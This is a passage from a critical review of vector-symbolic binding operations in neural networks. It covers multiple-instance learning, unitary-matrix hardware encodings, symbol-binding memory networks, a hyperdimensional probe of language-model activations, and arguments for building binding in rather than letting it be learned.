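The new operation did best on all eight label datasets and all five image datasets. Its lead over plain multiplication was under two points in the image columns above, and the ranking of the other operations varied by task. These experiments compare binding operators with each other, but they don't test whether binding itself helps. The image system needs binding to hide anything, and even with binding it doesn't guarantee privacy. On MNIST, clustering the server's outputs partly recovered the digits with every operator.

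Learned embeddings used as fillers do not have components of ±1. *Sutra* (2026) binds frozen embeddings from language and protein models by multiplying them by a random rotation matrix generated from the role. A rotation can be inverted exactly whatever the embedding's components are, so the embeddings need no conversion to ±1.

### Logical rules, order and memory

Some designers use these methods to make a network obey a rule. In multiple-instance learning, a label applies to a whole bag of items, and a bag is positive if and only if at least one item is. For example, a tissue slide shows cancer if any patch of it does. Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues note in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) that many neural networks for this task break the rule, for instance by treating some items as evidence against cancer.

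They train an encoder whose outputs have the same average, average size and length as Alam and colleagues' random codes. The system replaces each output with the nearest of a few typical vectors, then takes the dot product of that vector with each of a set of learned "concept" vectors. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides, it was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 69.0% and 69.8% for two earlier methods that follow the rule and 86.8% for one that doesn't.

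This system passed a published set of tests for obeying the rule, but its design doesn't guarantee that it always will. The classifier scores each concept by its best match among the patches, then takes the lowest of these scores. If one patch matches only the first concept and another matches only the second, each patch gets a low score alone, but together they get a high one, so a bag can be positive without containing a positive patch. The results also aren't evidence for binding, because the classifier never binds anything. The ablations vary the image network and the overlap between patches, but none removes the constraints on the codes.

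Another reason to change the binding operator is to represent order. Programs usually record order by shuffling a vector's components, which forces a chip to move every component through memory while doing almost no computation. Chung, Lillemark and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration…*, use a representation in which each component is a small *m* × *m* unitary matrix, the complex-valued counterpart of a rotation. Binding two vectors multiplies their corresponding matrices, so the result depends on the order of the vectors.

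Chung and colleagues prove that comparing two such representations gives the same result as listing each one's matrix entries as a vector and taking the dot product. A chip can therefore train and classify with standard dot-product hardware. Their 28-nanometre design was 1.36 to 1.56 times as fast as a program on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor and 16 to 19 times as energy-efficient.

These figures measure the chip, not the effect of order-sensitive binding on accuracy. The encoding suggests that such binding can't improve accuracy for single inputs. Each block is *Q*Λ(*x*), where *Q* is a fixed unitary matrix and only the diagonal matrix Λ depends on the input. When two inputs are compared, *Q* cancels, which leaves ordinary random Fourier features with *m* times as many numbers to store. Any benefit would appear only when a program binds several encoded items and their order matters.

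Binding can also replace part of what a recurrent network does. An emergent symbol binding network stores items in a memory under learned keys, and a recurrent controller works only with the keys, so it can apply a rule to items it has never seen. Carzaniga and colleagues replaced the controller with a plain multilayer network and supplied the order of the items through vector-symbolic position codes. They changed how the keys interact but left the stored contents and the lookup unchanged, which makes the change easier to interpret. However, the controller and the position codes changed together. A plain network has no memory of earlier steps, so the most informative controls would be the plain network with ordinary position numbers and the recurrent one with the vector-symbolic codes.

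### Reading a language model with hypervectors

A designer can also leave the language model alone and build the algebra into a tool for reading it. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, worked with analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". They gave a language model the text without its last word and took the vectors at the final token from the later half of the layers. A separate network with 55 to 71 million weights then learned to turn those vectors into

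*Denmark* × *krone* + *Mexico* × *peso*

with each component rounded to +1 or −1, where × is componentwise multiplication and each of 2,996 words has a random code of 4,096 components. Unbinding the result with *Mexico* should give *peso*.

The predicted codes had a cosine of up to 0.89 with the correct ones. If rounding turns ties into −1, the baseline is about 0.5 rather than 0. Two products cancel at half of the positions, so three quarters of the target is then −1, and a probe that always outputs −1 scores 0.5. In tests on six models, the probe recovered both the key and the missing word in 76% of cases on average, from 60% for GPT-2 to 85% for Llama 3.1, and recovered nothing in 12%. For mathematical analogies with Llama 4 and OLMo-2, it recovered nothing in about 90% of cases.

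These results don't show that language models multiply vectors. Bronzini and colleagues put the products into the probe's training targets, so the probe would output products however the model stored the pair. The probe may even have supplied the answer itself, because the test sentences used a new template ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to") but the same word pairs as the training sentences. A probe that could detect *Mexico* in the activations could have learned in training that *peso* goes with it.

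This bears on one of their more striking findings. Llama 4 often failed to put the right word among its top five predictions, and in 70% of those cases the probe still recovered it. Bronzini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the answer but fails to output it. The probe may instead have learned the answer in its own training, without the model representing it. Their control, which feeds the probe shuffled activations, can't distinguish these explanations, because shuffling also removes the information that the question was about Mexico. Withholding whole pairs from the probe's training would distinguish them, as would testing on texts that state false pairings. The main analysis also didn't change the model's activations, so it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads.

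### Would a large network learn to bind anyway?

A built-in binding operation may be unnecessary if ordinary training already produces binding. The language models in the previous section match pairs without one, and McCoy and colleagues could edit a sentence's structure inside a trained model with a formula that applied to new words.

*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) follows the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in arguing that, in principle, a network with no operation defined over variables doesn't gain one by having more parameters. That may be true of a plain network of neurons, although Li and Webb's small multilayer perceptron did learn to apply rules to new symbols. The claim is hard to maintain for transformers, because an attention head finds a match and copies whatever is stored there, using the same operation for any content.

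A better argument for building in binding is that the network needs less training data. Li and Webb's transformer had to train on hundreds of different tokens before it relied on a rule rather than on particular tokens, whereas multiplication works on a new random vector immediately. Hersche and colleagues trained their system without one pairing of rule and attribute, such as "the type stays constant", and then tested it on that pairing. It beat two trained networks by a wide margin. But its designers had written each rule so that it could apply to any attribute, which gave the system the generalisation that the other networks had to learn.

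When the vector has a fixed length, built-in binding is exact only for a single pair, as *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) explains. Some designers therefore learn part of the operation. *Neuromorphic Non-Orthogonal Multiple Access for Parallel Remote Inference via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) keeps a fixed binding but allows a learned operation in place of its exact inverse, because the remaining noise can matter at realistic lengths. A fixed operation does guarantee predictable errors, so one can calculate beforehand how many pairs a vector of a given length will hold. By contrast, researchers had to discover by experiment that language models lose track of position in the middle of a list.

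The hardware argument is the easiest to check, but it depends on the efficiency of the whole system. An efficient binding operation saves little if a large image network has to run first, as in Hersche and colleagues' system.

A fair test would compare versions of one network that differ only in how they combine two vectors. One would use a fixed binding, another a learned binding with the same number of weights, and a third plain addition without binding. All versions would need the same amount of tuning and the same labels, since the true rules in Hersche and colleagues' training data help a lot. The test set should contain combinations that never occurred in training, because a network can memorise the ones that did. The amount of training data should also vary. If built-in binding mainly saves data, its advantage should be largest with few examples and disappear as more are added, which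 a comparison at a single size would not show.
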